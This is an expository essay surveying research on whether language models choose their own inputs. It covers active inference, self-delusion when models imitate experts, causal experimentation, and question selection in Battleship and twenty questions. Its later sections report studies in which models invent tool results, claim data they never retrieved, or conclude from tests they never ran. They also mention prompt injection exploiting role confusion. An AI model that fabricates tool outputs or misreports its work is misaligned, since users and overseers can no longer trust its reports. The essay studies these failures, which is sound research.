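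In the interview with Filan, Kulveit said that an active inference system without built-in preferences would explore a little, to find out where its inputs come from, and otherwise try to make its surroundings more predictable. Animals have what the theory calls fixed priors, which push them to act. For example, an animal keeps expecting a certain body temperature however cold it gets. Kulveit agreed that a model fresh from pretraining has no real equivalent, but thought that later stages of training might fix some of its beliefs in a similar way.

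Wen proposes to supply the missing drive from outside. A language model would model the world, and an active inference procedure around it would choose the actions. Wen's example is a laboratory assistant that is told to finish an enzyme test efficiently and notices that the mixture has turned acidic. A system that maximizes a simple reward for speed might pour in concentrated base. One that minimizes expected free energy would measure the acidity first, because it has preferences about safety and gains from resolving the uncertainty. Somebody still has to write down those preferences, so the design only moves some of the work that Wen hopes to avoid. The combined system would meet the guidance condition because it would choose its observations by what it lacked, but the language model inside it would only make the predictions that the procedure used.

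### Learning from a loop and merely using one

As described earlier, Pezzulo and colleagues hold that generative AI learns passively and that genuine understanding needs purposive interaction through a body. In *Shared worlds, shared minds*, Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025) argue that the models companies now train "cannot actively choose what to attend to, read or ignore" and cannot direct their own learning. In animals, action shapes input on every timescale. An eye movement precedes almost every visual sensation, a hungry animal changes its surroundings to get food, and a learner's own actions determine what it has the chance to learn. Over longer periods, societies rebuild the environments in which their children grow up. Even a child who only watches a teacher has reasons for watching and does so with other people.

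A search tool gives a language model something like the fastest of these loops, since the model can pick what it reads next, but not the loop in which experience builds the learner. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston treat this learning condition as decisive, and they require that a system has formed its model of the world from inputs it chose. Showing that a language model writes excellent queries would therefore not satisfy them.

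They allow that choosing might be unnecessary if the data were large and varied enough to contain every relationship that matters. But they argue that learners who select their inputs can find out what causes what, and that learning only from human text may limit a system to what people know and have written down. They describe no experiment that decides between these possibilities. The kitten carousel doesn't decide between them either, because the carried kittens had no large body of recorded experience to make up for being carried. They also say that systems without a body could learn by interaction, such as a digital sports coach that finds out which advice improves an athlete's results. This is a concession compared with *Generating meaning*, which gives the body a central place. If a coach can learn this way, a model with a search engine can too, in principle.

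Kulveit and colleagues, replying to *Generating meaning*, call passivity a matter of degree. They count every token in a conversation as a tiny action. They also borrow a distinction between having a tangible body and being physically situated, which means being able to affect some part of the world and be affected by it. Language models lack a tangible body but are situated. They accept web search as a minimal way to close the loop from a model's actions back to the model, along with a training environment in which the model's actions affect its reward. But they add that nothing the model does after release feeds into its later training, which they regard as the main remaining gap.

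Filan asked Kulveit why the gap should matter, since a model already responds to its own tokens. Kulveit agreed that the loop closes while the model is running, but compared this to having a short-term memory and never storing what is in it. Nearly all of a model's concepts come from pretraining, which has no loop. Kulveit added a "super speculative" guess that a system trained this way might find it hard to learn cause and effect properly later.

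Both sides treat the learning condition as decisive and think that search during use leaves most of it unmet. They disagree about whether the gap is a difference of kind or of degree. Kulveit and colleagues make the stronger case, for degree, because they can name and rank intermediate cases. But a difference of degree can still be enormous. In 2023 they estimated that new generations of a model were about a year apart. At the pace people kept in the visual search experiment, someone awake for sixteen hours a day makes around 75 million fixations in a year, and each is a chance to learn from the result of a choice. The gap matters less if changes in the context count as learning, since the loop is then mostly closed, than if learning requires a change in the weights.

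### The enactivist demand

Enactivists, who trace the mind to the way living things maintain themselves, think the central issue is what a system gathers information for, which the dispute so far has left open. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, set out the enactivist view and try to reconcile it with active inference. They begin with two pendulums hanging from the same beam, which carries the motion of each to the other until they swing together. The mathematics of free energy can describe each pendulum as inferring what the other is doing. Kiverstein and colleagues call this "mere" active inference. It requires no agent and no choice, and neither pendulum can change its relation to the other.

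A living thing differs in two ways. It has autonomy, in the sense that its parts continually produce and sustain one another and would break down if they stopped. It also has adaptivity, which means that it regulates its dealings with its surroundings to stay away from conditions that would destroy it. A bacterium swims toward food and away from toxins. The surroundings affect the bacterium as much as it affects them, but only the bacterium adjusts the relationship to suit its needs. Enactivists call this interactional asymmetry. (Some critics argue that the mathematics of free energy applies only to symmetrical interactions and so can't describe such a system. Kiverstein and colleagues think it is too early to conclude that.)

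A language model in a tool loop falls far short of this requirement. The harness starts the loop, supplies the tools and ends the loop when the model reaches a limit. If every search fails, the user gets a bad answer, but the model's continued existence doesn't depend on the result. Training inside a loop does change weights that produce bad searches, but the developers' procedure regulates those changes.

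Some enactivists have suggested a weaker requirement, that an artificial system have habits rather than a metabolism. A habit such as drinking coffee every morning persists because the person repeats it, and would fade otherwise. A robot with habits like this would have something of its own to maintain. Deployed language models seem to fail this test as well, because their weights are frozen, so running ten thousand searches doesn't make a model any more or less disposed to search.

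For enactivists, then, the guidance condition is decisive, but in a stricter form than the one used here. The choice of observation must depend on what the system needs for itself, not just on what it needs to know for a task somebody else set. This seems too strict as a test of input selection. The people who searched for a striped patch in visual noise did so because an experimenter asked them to, but they still chose where to look according to what they had already seen. An enactivist can correctly answer that these people had their own reasons for taking part. Those reasons explain why they searched, but not why they looked left rather than right, which depended on the probabilities of the remaining locations. The enactivist condition is better suited to the question of whose goals a system has.

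Kiverstein and colleagues also raise a problem for active inference that applies directly to language models. An agent in the real world has endless possible actions and no time to compute the expected free energy of each. Most active inference models have avoided this problem because their designers gave them a short list of actions in advance, and language models with tools get such a list too.

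### Actions taken for the sake of evidence

In 1994 the cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio distinguished pragmatic actions, which advance a task, from epistemic actions, which uncover information or make it easier to use. Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a Rubik's Cube. Twisting one face is pragmatic because it changes the puzzle and may bring it closer to a solution. Turning the whole cube over is epistemic because it lets you see another side without changing the puzzle. If a program showed a model only one face of the cube, the model could not work out the stickers on the others by reasoning about that face.

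Liu and colleagues describe three modes of epistemic action. In acquisition, the system obtains evidence it lacks, for instance by searching, asking the user to clarify or taking a measurement. In transformation, it puts evidence it already has into a more useful form, such as by breaking a total down into its parts. In probing, it creates evidence that does not exist yet. For example, a model in a simulated laboratory can test whether an unknown material conducts electricity by building a circuit with it, which gives a result that no search engine could have provided.

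An example from Kulveit and colleagues also shows what probing can do. Imagine that you can see only the feeds from dozens of security cameras in a large building, and you want to know which figure is you. You could look for someone with your hair color, but it is much quicker to wave a hand and see who waves.

The modes overlap. Liu and colleagues list a change of viewpoint under transformation, but turning the cube also reveals stickers that were out of sight, which fits their definition of acquisition. An ideal reasoner learns nothing from a pure transformation such as sorting a long table by date, so the expected information gain is 0 bits. Sorting can still have value under Howard's rule, because $V(I)$ depends on what a particular system can do with its evidence, and a system that misses a trend in the unsorted table may detect it in the sorted one. A model that sorts the table with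 a tool has selected an input, because the result enters its context as a new observation, but a model that only rearranges the rows in its own reasoning has taken in nothing from outside.

Howard's rule ranks a list of available actions, and Liu and colleagues emphasize that the harness determines that list. A model with only a search tool cannot run an experiment, even if it estimates the experiment's value perfectly. A model that receives only still screenshots has few ways to get more evidence. If the harness replaces a long document with a summary and discards the original, the model cannot check what the summary left out. Human bodies also limit what people can observe, but a harness is usually more restrictive. However, a model that can write and run code can build many transformations and probes that its developers never thought of.

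On this account, as on the formal standards, whether a model chooses its inputs depends on what guides its actions. Liu and colleagues accept that language models already search, inspect pages and run commands. They doubt that models judge well whether the evidence at hand is good enough to decide on, and which action would improve it. You can't tell from a record of tool calls how well a model judges this, because the same search can be an attempt to resolve a doubt or a routine step. In the *Curious* transcript, the model's third search was close to a zero-bit question, but in a list of calls it would look as purposeful as the second. Liu and colleagues therefore want the record to include the pending decision, the evidence before and after the action, and the change the model expected.

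They also propose a test that compares two versions of a task, using the same model and the same available pragmatic actions. In the first version, the experimenter tells the model which epistemic action to take. In the second, the same action is available, but the model has to detect that the action is needed. A model that succeeds only in the first version can use evidence when told how to get it, but cannot detect when evidence is missing.

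## Acting after learning only from records of others

When a language model first starts searching, it can rely only on what it learned from records of other people's searches. Its pretraining text includes lab reports, histories written from archives, and long forum threads in which someone tracks down a bug. These records show how competent people look for things, but they often leave out what those people knew when they decided where to look. A model that imitates their choices without that knowledge can draw false conclusions from its own choices.

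### Observing a choice and making one

You can learn things from observing a choice that you can't learn from making it yourself. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) illustrates this with a farmer's lawn sprinkler, which runs longer in some seasons than in others. If you find that it has been running for ten minutes, you learn something about the season, and so about how much rain there has probably been. If you switch it on for ten minutes yourself, it wets the path just as much, but you learn nothing about the season. Inferring how slippery the path is ($s$) from how long you found the sprinkler running ($d$) is conditioning, written $p(s\mid d)$. Switching it on yourself is an intervention, written $p(s\mid do(d))$. To calculate the effect of an intervention, you remove the season's influence on the sprinkler from your model and leave everything else unchanged.

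Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, showed what goes wrong when a predictor confuses the two. In their example, a prize is equally likely to be in either of two closed boxes, and a frog is in the other. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records don't include what the expert knew. The model predicts these records as well as possible. It gives each box a probability of 1/2, and once the expert opens box 1, it correctly becomes certain that the prize is there.

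Now the model has to choose a box itself, with no information about where the prize is, so it picks one at random, say box 1. If it then treats its own choice the way it treated the expert's, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1. It would have done the same for box 2 if it had picked that one. The correct probability after a random choice is still 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this mistake self-delusion.

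Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact (here, which box holds the prize), $a$ the action and $o$ the observation that follows. A model that conditions on its own action calculates

$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\;\propto\;P(o\mid\theta,a)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(\theta),$$

while one that treats the action as an intervention calculates

$$P(\theta\mid do(a),o)\;\propto\;P(o\mid\theta,a)\,P(\theta).$$

The sign $\propto$ means that the model computes the right-hand side for every possible $\theta$ and then scales the results to add up to 1. The formulas differ only in the factor $P(a\mid\theta)$, the probability that the expert would act this way if $\theta$ were true. That factor belongs in the calculation when the expert acted, but not when the model acted without knowing $\theta$, because the model's choice of action is then not evidence about $\theta$. Both formulas include the result $o$, so the model can still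 learn from the effects of its actions.

Choosing the right formula requires knowing what causes what. If somebody filled the boxes after seeing the choice and always put the prize in the chosen box, the records would look exactly the same, but the model's certainty would be justified.

Opening the box would expose the mistake in the box example, but in a longer task the mistake can reinforce itself. Ortega and colleagues simulated a player who pulls one of five levers in each of twenty rounds. The best lever pays out 75 percent of the time and each of the others 25 percent. The expert knows which lever is best, but pulls it only 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. If the model pulls lever 3 and treats that pull as an expert's, the pull multiplies the odds that lever 3, rather than any other given lever, is the best by six (0.6 against 0.1). Winning nothing then divides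 those odds by only three (0.25 against 0.75), so they end up twice as high as they were before the pull.

In two of three runs, the model that conditioned on its own pulls settled on a wrong lever. In one of those runs, it pulled lever 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. The model that treated its pulls as interventions tried more levers early and ended up mostly pulling the best one in all three runs. Three runs are only a demonstration, but the arithmetic shows why the first model kept pulling the same lever despite losing.

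### An empty search result

The same calculation applies to a search. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model needs a record that is equally likely to be in archive A or archive B. In the model's training data, experts picked the right archive 90 percent of the time. A search of the right archive returns the record 80 percent of the time, and a search of the wrong one never does. The model doesn't know where the record is, picks archive A, and gets an empty result.

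If it treats its own query as evidence, the probability that the record is in archive A is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.9\times0.2}{0.5\times0.9\times0.2+0.5\times0.1\times1}\approx0.64.$$

If it treats the query as an intervention, the probability is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.2}{0.5\times0.2+0.5\times1}\approx0.17.$$

After the empty result, the model should turn to archive B, but the first calculation leaves it more confident in archive A than it was before searching. If it then chose its next archive as the experts would have, it would return to archive A 61 percent of the time, instead of 23 percent. After a second empty result from archive A, its confidence would rise to 76 percent, when it should have fallen to 4 percent. The model would still choose its queries based on what information it judges it lacks, but that judgment would be wrong.

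These figures for repeated searches assume that each search can miss the record independently and that the experts chose an archive afresh each time. Real researchers usually try somewhere else after an empty result, and a model that learned this habit from their records would make a smaller mistake. The model's own guesses also mislead it more when the experts in its training data were better at knowing where to look. If they had picked the right archive only 60 percent of the time, the mistaken calculation would give archive A a 23 percent chance after the first empty result, close to the correct 17 percent.

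*The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a real case much like this. The language model Qwen3-32B, which had tools for querying a factory's data, searched for quality problems at BOND-1, a station that did not exist. The query returned zero rows, and the model reported that the bonding station's quality was excellent. An engineer who types in a station's name normally knows that the station exists, so an empty result usually means that no failures were recorded. The model had guessed the name, so it had no such assurance that the station existed. In a follow-up experiment with 72 tool calls, the model made up 43 percent of the identifiers it used. The case fits Ortega and colleagues' account but doesn't prove it, because a model could also simply misread an empty table as a clean record.

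A model can make this error without using a tool. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that has no information about who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". Its context now contains the statement that Maxwell is the author. People who wrote such statements in the training data usually had evidence for them, so the model may treat its own guess as fact and build on it.

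### When the error disappears, and how to correct it

Self-delusion can occur only if the people in the records knew something that the model can't see. If they were guessing, the two formulas agree. The formulas also agree if the context reveals what the people knew, because their choice then adds no information. In the archive example, the user might mention that the record has a shelf mark from archive B. A sufficiently informative result also removes the error, since finding the record in archive A establishes its location under either formula. Ortega and colleagues therefore expect the effect to be negligible in many practical tasks.

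Douglas and colleagues point out that even a perfect predictor of its training data has this problem, so a bigger model or more records of the same kind would not help.

Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy called counterfactual teaching. During training, the model chooses an action and continues from whatever happens. An expert who knows the hidden fact then reveals what they would have done at that point, and training makes the model more likely to choose that action in that situation. The model's earlier choices stay in its history, but they depend on the hidden fact only through what the model has observed, so it learns not to treat them as evidence about that fact.

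This method needs an expert who is available throughout training, so old records are not enough. If the model opens box 2 where the recorded expert opened box 1, the record does not show what would have happened next. The trainer can't switch to a record in which an expert opened box 2 either, because in that record the prize was in box 2. Ortega and colleagues left open how to correct the error from records alone.

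Douglas and colleagues showed that training a model on its own actions can work without an expert. In their game, the player has to find the secret code for a padlock's 15 switches. Only the last five switches of the code changed between games. The experts in the training data, and no one else, knew those five, so they always opened the lock without a wrong guess. A small model trained on their games therefore predicted that the lock would open after its own guesses too. The researchers then had the model play, marked the games in which it failed to find the code, and trained it on the results.

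The extra training reduced delusion, measured as the gap between the model's expectations and the truth, from 1.39 to 0.18. The share of games in which the model found the code barely changed, from 16.3 to 17.1 percent, so it mainly learned what to expect from its guesses. The expert records were still very useful, since a model trained only on random play found the code in 0.05 percent of games.

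Imitation can also mislead a model about its future actions. Douglas and colleagues describe a three-round game in which a player picks a diamond or a heart each round. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever the player does afterward, and anything else loses. Among players who pick at random, two thirds of the winners started with a heart. A model that imitates those winners could win every time with diamonds, but it will usually start with a heart because it chooses as if a random player were going to make its next moves.

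A line of inquiry can have the same structure, when an opening query is worthwhile only if good queries follow it. A model that learned from people who usually gave up halfway might avoid such queries. Further training on the model's own actions should help here too. In tic-tac-toe, two rounds of training on its own games raised the average score of a model that played first from 0.71 to 0.83, with a win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Post-training in a tool loop, like that of Jin and colleagues, also lets a model learn from its own actions.

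### What agents learned from watching experiments

The two-box argument shows one way imitation can fail, but not how often it does. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested whether an agent could, in effect, become a scientist by reading a textbook about other people's experiments.

The simplest task had five variables, A to E, whose influences on one another changed from episode to episode. On each of five turns, the agent could set one variable to a high or low value and see how the others changed. It then received a target variable to make as high as possible. In the training data, an expert set each variable once, then used the results to choose the best action. The agent learned only by imitating these records, in which D never influenced E, even indirectly. In the tests, E depended mainly on D or on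 a variable that acted through D.

The agent earned close to the maximum reward in these tests, and its choices agreed with the expert's significantly more often than with any of the simple rules the researchers tried. Such rules, like repeating the action that had produced the highest value so far or changing the variable most correlated with the target, could have earned it some reward. The agent had evidently learned a way of using experiments that worked for a causal link it had never seen.

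The agent still had to do experiments to perform well. When Lampinen and colleagues removed the experiments from both training and testing, performance fell sharply. Letting the agent watch the variables change on their own helped, but much less than letting it intervene. An observer may see two variables rise together without being able to tell whether one causes the other or a third causes both.

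This is strong evidence that pretraining without a loop does not prevent a system from experimenting well later. The agent needed control over its input to investigate a new system, but not while it was learning how to investigate. It did need varied training data. The original data covered 1,277 possible causal structures. With 428, the agent generalized less well, and with 195 it generalized poorly.

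These agents also avoided self-delusion, and the design of the task helps explain why. The expert started with a random variable and worked through the rest in order, so its experiments revealed nothing about the hidden structure beyond their results, which the agent also saw. An expert with inside knowledge might have gone straight to the variables that mattered and left shorter records, but an agent that imitated those records could have mistaken its own guesses for the expert's knowledge.

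Because the expert followed a fixed routine, the five-variable task also provides little evidence about guidance. A version with ten variables required more selection, because only five mattered in each episode. A cue identified those five, and the agent learned to experiment on exactly those, even for combinations missing from the training data. So it could adapt its experiments to new information, but it did not have to work out which variables were worth testing.

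In a more complex task, the agent saw objects on a screen that differed in color, shape and texture. Only one of these features determined the reward, and the agent had to find out which by picking up objects that were unique in that feature. It could change an object's features with a magic wand. For example, it could make one object the only square, then pick it up to test whether shape determined the reward. After three trials it lost the wand and had to choose among objects that were each unique in a different feature. The trained agents could do this with new combinations of features, and with starting arrangements that made the experiments harder than any in training.

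During training, the agents also had to predict short explanations, such as one saying that shape was the relevant feature and that the object was uniquely square. Agents trained without explanations learned much less well. In a related experiment, the rewarded object in training was always unique in color, shape and texture, so the agents could not tell from the rewards which feature mattered. Those that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose by shape, and those that had learned to predict explanations about texture chose by texture.

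A language model's training text is full of such explanations. Lampinen and colleagues cite this in response to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who had argued that systems that only fit observed data cannot reason about actions and experiments. They argue that text can contain the results of interventions. Data from an experiment are still experimental when you read them in a scientific paper instead of running the experiment yourself.

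To test a language model, they put the task with the objects into words and gave it to Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights and had received no post-training. The prompt contained four worked examples in which only two of the three features, such as color and shape, mattered. In the test, the third feature mattered. Chinchilla could find and use this new feature if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning, and did so most reliably if they included both. The researchers had picked the best of ten prompts by testing them on the two familiar features, so the results show what the model could do with a good prompt.

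Chinchilla's success is weaker evidence of guidance than it may appear. The expert in the examples always tested color, then shape, then texture, even after finding the answer. When the examples came from an expert that stopped testing further features once it had the answer, the model did worse, and far worse when texture was the new feature. That expert never tested texture in the examples, which may explain much of the drop. Still, in the version that worked well, the model could follow a fixed routine without working out what it still needed to find out.

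Lampinen and colleagues note that active learning can be much more effective than passive learning for people, animals and artificial agents, and they expected language models with interactive training to develop more robust strategies. The causal systems they studied were small and allowed few kinds of experiment.

*Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026), a later project, combines the two kinds of learning. The paper describes a pretrained language model that starts with causal knowledge from scientific text. At each step, the model receives a prompt describing the findings so far and proposes the next intervention. Further training improves these proposals. Reading about experiments thus gives the model a starting point for practice, much as receiving random examples first helped people in MacDonald and Frank's antenna study.

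### Distinguishing output from observation

A model can treat its own words as an intervention only if it can distinguish them from text that came from outside. Pretraining does not reward learning this distinction, because the model wrote none of the text, but post-training appears to.

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, gave Llama-3.1-70B answers that it and four other models had written to 20 prompts, and measured how uncertain it was about each next token. The post-trained version was clearly less uncertain on its own text, while the pretrained version showed almost no difference on the same texts. They repeated the comparison among all five models, and each was least uncertain on its own text. This reduction in uncertainty was close to zero in models with about two billion weights and between 0.14 and 0.58 bits per token in models with around 70 billion.

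This takes surprisingly little training. Asvin G. and Lindsey compared versions of the model OLMo-3 from successive stages of training. The effect appeared as soon as the model learned to imitate sample answers, but only for text labelled as the assistant's. The next stage, which trained the model on preferences between answers, extended the effect to text without that label. Neither stage trained the model on the consequences of its own output, so a model can begin to recognize its own text without the kind of feedback that corrected the padlock model.

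Llama could also report when someone else had written the start of its answer. For example, the researchers asked it to think of any food, but began its answer with "Haggis is". Afterward the model had to judge whether someone else had written the start. For the five topics on which detection worked reliably, it gave a probability between 56 and 99 percent that someone had.

The model appears to make this judgment by comparing the answer with a plan it formed while processing the prompt. When the researchers replaced its internal representation of the prompt with one from a prompt specifically about haggis, the answer no longer conflicted with the plan. The reported probability fell below 1 percent for four of the five topics and to 16 percent for the fifth.

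A model could recognize that "Maxwell" was its own guess and still treat the guess as evidence that Maxwell is the author. Greater certainty about the next word doesn't show whether a model has made this mistake. Asvin G. and Lindsey also did not test contexts in which a model's own text alternates with tool results. There is some reason for concern about those contexts because, according to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), models' internal representations of who is speaking depend more on the style of a text than on its role label.

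Sometimes a model writes a tool's result itself. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested 13 older models with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. Depending on the model, it reported a tool's result when no tool had run in 0 to 42.5 percent of runs. These figures are lower bounds because the detection method missed some cases.

The harness caused part of the failure because it did not stop the model after a tool call. The model could write a call and a final answer in the same output, and the harness would accept the answer without running the call. This accounted for 462 of the 469 runs in which commercial models obtained no tool result. The open model Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61 percent of runs with this harness and in 93.5 percent when it could use its native format. The failure also occurs outside the laboratory. *AgentRobustBench*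 (2026) cites a software bug report in which a model wrote its own tool response instead of waiting for the real one, and another in which a model claimed to have data without calling the tool.

Gurram also tested whether models detect a mismatch between what they asked for and what they receive, which is roughly what an efference copy allows a brain to do. After the model had written its call, the harness changed one detail, such as replacing London with Manchester in a weather request. The model could discover the change only from the result. The models seldom caught the mismatch and corrected it. In runs where the altered call went through without an error, 71 percent of final answers were wrong, compared with 26 percent on the same tasks without the change. Overall, the change turned 286 correct answers into wrong ones, and in 157 of those cases the model never made the call with the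 right details.

A tool can also run and return nothing useful. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 688 questions that it could answer only with a tool, and made every tool fail. When the result was marked as an error, the model always reported the failure honestly. When the status was "ok" but the value was blacked out, 45.3 percent of its answers were dishonest. (This includes presenting the blacked-out text as the answer or giving a false excuse, as well as inventing a value.)

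Across all kinds of failure, 14.1 percent of answers were dishonest. The rate fell to 0.87 percent when Sethi and colleagues added a sentence requiring the model to state, before answering, whether the retrieval had worked. So the model could usually tell that it had received nothing usable, but it did not always act on this without the added instruction.

Incomplete results can also lead agents to make things up. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that agents fabricated mostly in runs where they had retried a failed call at most once. When a tool returned only part of the data, they repeated the call in only 55 of 609 runs. Even the DeepSeek model, which fabricated least overall, did so in 27.2 percent of its runs with partial data.

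The archive calculation predicts that a model misled by its own query would keep returning to archive A, but these agents accepted what they had and stopped looking. Their failures may have more to do with pressure to give an answer than with self-delusion. A direct test would give a model the archive problem and vary only who picked archive A. After an empty result, the model should put the probability at 64 percent if an expert made the choice, and at 17 percent if the model itself or a random program did.

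Newer models invent tool results much less often. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test whose tasks required a tool the model did not have, such as one for running code. Mythos Preview avoided making things up in 84.8 percent of cases, compared with 26.0 percent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Earlier models had often written out both a tool call and its result, as if a program had run. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Mythos 5 still includes a case in which the model concluded that it had found a security issue, based on a test it had never run.

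## Experiments on which question a model asks

Games are the easiest way to test whether a model's questions depend on the information it lacks. If researchers know every answer that is still possible, they can calculate how much each question should reveal and compare the model's choice with the alternatives.

### Battleship with questions

In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) turned the board game Battleship into a cooperative game for two players. Four ships, each two to five squares long, are hidden on a grid of 64 squares. The Captain tries to sink them in as few shots as possible, with a limit of 40, and may ask up to 15 yes/no questions. The Spotter, who sees the whole board, answers them. Forty-two people played 126 games in pairs. Three language models then played as Captain on the same 18 boards, with GPT-5 as the Spotter.

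To score a question, the researchers translate it into a short program that takes a board and returns yes or no. They run this program on many boards that fit what the Captain has seen and heard so far. Let $p$ be the share of boards on which the answer is yes, with more probable boards counting for more, and let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that the Spotter gets the answer wrong. The expected information gain is then

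$$\mathrm{EIG}(q)=H_b\big(\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,p\big)-H_b(\varepsilon),$$

where $H_b(x)$ is the entropy of a yes/no outcome with probability $x$. Grand and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.1. A question that splits the boards evenly then gains 0.53 bits, the most that any question can. One that is true of 90 percent of the boards gains 0.21 bits, and one that is true of all of them gains nothing.

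Llama-4-Scout, a fairly small model, asked questions with zero gain 18.5 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent for GPT-4o, 2.8 percent for people and 0.2 percent for GPT-5. In one game, Llama-4-Scout asked whether there was a ship in row A when the answer already followed from the game so far.

GPT-5's questions were also more informative, averaging 0.47 bits compared with 0.35 for people's. Both asked about eight questions per game, while the two weaker models used nearly all 15. GPT-5 averaged 22.8 shots per game and people averaged 28.3. But the people were ordinary players recruited online, and Valerio Pepe, one of the study's two lead authors, said in MIT News' *Teaching AI agents to ask better questions by playing "Battleship"* (2026) that expert players are still hard for any model to beat.

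GPT-5's result is good evidence of guidance. A model that asked questions from a fixed list would sometimes ask about squares that its own shots had already revealed, but GPT-5 almost never asked a question whose answer it could have worked out. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had kept the board the same, changed only what the Captain had learned, and checked whether the next question changed to match.

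A zero-gain question is harder to interpret, because the score is calculated for a Captain who has drawn every possible conclusion from the evidence. A model that failed to work out what was in row A was still uncertain about it, and may have asked its question for that reason. In that case, the mistake was in how the model reasoned about evidence it already had.

### Adding a procedure that picks the question

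Grand and colleagues also tested whether a program could choose better questions from those a model proposes. The program keeps a collection of possible boards, each with a weight. After every answer, it multiplies a board's weight by 0.9 if the board agrees with the answer and by 0.1 if it disagrees, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. Because disagreeing boards keep some weight, one wrong answer does not rule out the true board.

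For each question, the model writes up to ten candidates. The program simulates the answer to each candidate on every board in the collection, calculates the candidate's expected information gain, and sends the Spotter the question with the highest gain.

| Captain | Bits per question, model alone | Bits per question, program picks | Targeting score, model alone | Targeting score, program picks |
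|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.242 | 0.469 | 0.367 | 0.393 |
| GPT-4o | 0.296 | 0.476 | 0.450 | 0.471 |
| GPT-5 | 0.470 | 0.499 | 0.716 | 0.698 |

The targeting score runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a Captain finds most of the ships and wastes few shots. People averaged 0.615. When the program picked Llama-4-Scout's questions, they yielded 0.227 bits more information, and almost all of them yielded some. But the model's targeting score hardly rose, which suggests that it used the answers poorly when deciding where to shoot.

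A program can also use the same collection of boards to choose the shots, by firing at the square most likely to contain a ship. With no questions, this method scores 0.614, about the same as people with their eight questions. With Llama-4-Scout's own questions added, it scores 0.685, and with the selected questions 0.741. So even the model's mediocre questions helped a program that drew the right conclusions from the answers, and better questions helped more.

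The full version of the program also decides when to ask and when to shoot. The researchers compared pairs of Captains on the same boards and counted a win for whichever sank the fleet in fewer shots. Llama-4-Scout's win rate against people rose from 8 to 82 percent. Against GPT-5 playing without the program, it rose from 0 to 67 percent, at about one percent of GPT-5's cost. Most of this improvement came from better shots rather than better questions.

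The method also worked in a version of Guess Who? with 100 characters and eight questions. Seven yes/no questions can distinguish 128 characters if each one halves the remaining candidates, so the limit allowed only one extra question. When the program chose both the questions and the final guess, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 62 to 90 percent and Llama-4-Scout's from 30 to 72 percent.

### Twenty questions without a list of answers

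The Battleship program depends on a hand-written generator of legal boards. Few real problems have such a generator, but a language model can suggest possibilities itself. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to twenty questions, where the player must identify a hidden animal, celebrity or thing without a list of candidates.

At each turn, the model lists candidates that might fit the answers so far. The harness has the model check each candidate against the earlier questions and discards those that contradict an answer. The model proposes new questions and estimates how each remaining candidate would answer them. The harness uses these estimates to calculate each question's expected information gain, then picks a question.

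Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the calculation with the example of a man born in the twentieth century. Asking whether he was born in the nineteenth gains no information. Asking whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal gains only about 0.01 bits, because the answer, though very unpredictable, would be almost as unpredictable if you knew who he was. Asking whether he is European gains 0.80 bits.

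Across six models and three categories, the procedure raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over prompting the model for a question. GPT-4o's rate rose from 45 to 93 percent on animals and from 45 to 86 percent on celebrities. When the harness instead chose the question with the most unpredictable answer, GPT-4o reached only 64 percent on celebrities, 22 points lower than with the procedure. Markant and Gureckis found a similar bias toward unpredictable outcomes in people.

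The step that throws out contradictory candidates mattered even more. Without it, GPT-4o's success on animals fell to 25 percent, well below what it achieved with no procedure. The models often listed candidates that earlier answers had ruled out, and became too confident too early. The filter uses the same model to judge whether a candidate fits an answer. GPT-4o could evidently do this well enough for one candidate and one answer at a time, but not reliably when it had to consider the whole conversation.

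### Does the model choose, or the harness?

When a program picks the question, the system as a whole meets the guidance condition, but it's less clear that the language model does. In Battleship, the model only suggests questions, while the program represents what is still unknown and compares the suggestions. The model contributes much more in twenty questions, where it produces the candidates, the questions and the predicted answers, and the program mostly filters and calculates.

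Choudhury and colleagues tested how much the calculation matters by giving the model the same candidate questions and asking it to pick the most informative one itself. GPT-4o's success on animals dropped from 93 to 70 percent, and Mistral-Large's success on celebrities from 91 to 36 percent. These models had the knowledge to choose well but could not reliably use it to choose. When the calculation picks the question, the harness does most of the selecting, as it would in Wen's design, where an active inference procedure chooses the actions.

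By contrast, GPT-5's questions in Battleship improved by only 0.03 bits when the program picked them, and its targeting score did not improve. Grand and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 may already use an effective strategy of this kind internally, in which case the model itself chooses its questions.

People may also suggest ideas quickly and compare them more slowly. In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026) built a system on this idea, in which a language model proposes hypotheses and experiments, and a Bayesian procedure weighs the hypotheses and picks the experiment with the highest expected information gain. The researchers compared the system with people playing Zendo, a game in which players build structures from colored shapes and learn whether each one fits a hidden rule. After seven experiments, the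 players judged eight new structures. The combined system matched their judgments better than a language model alone. The match got worse when the system had too much computing power, as one would expect if people consider only a few hypotheses.

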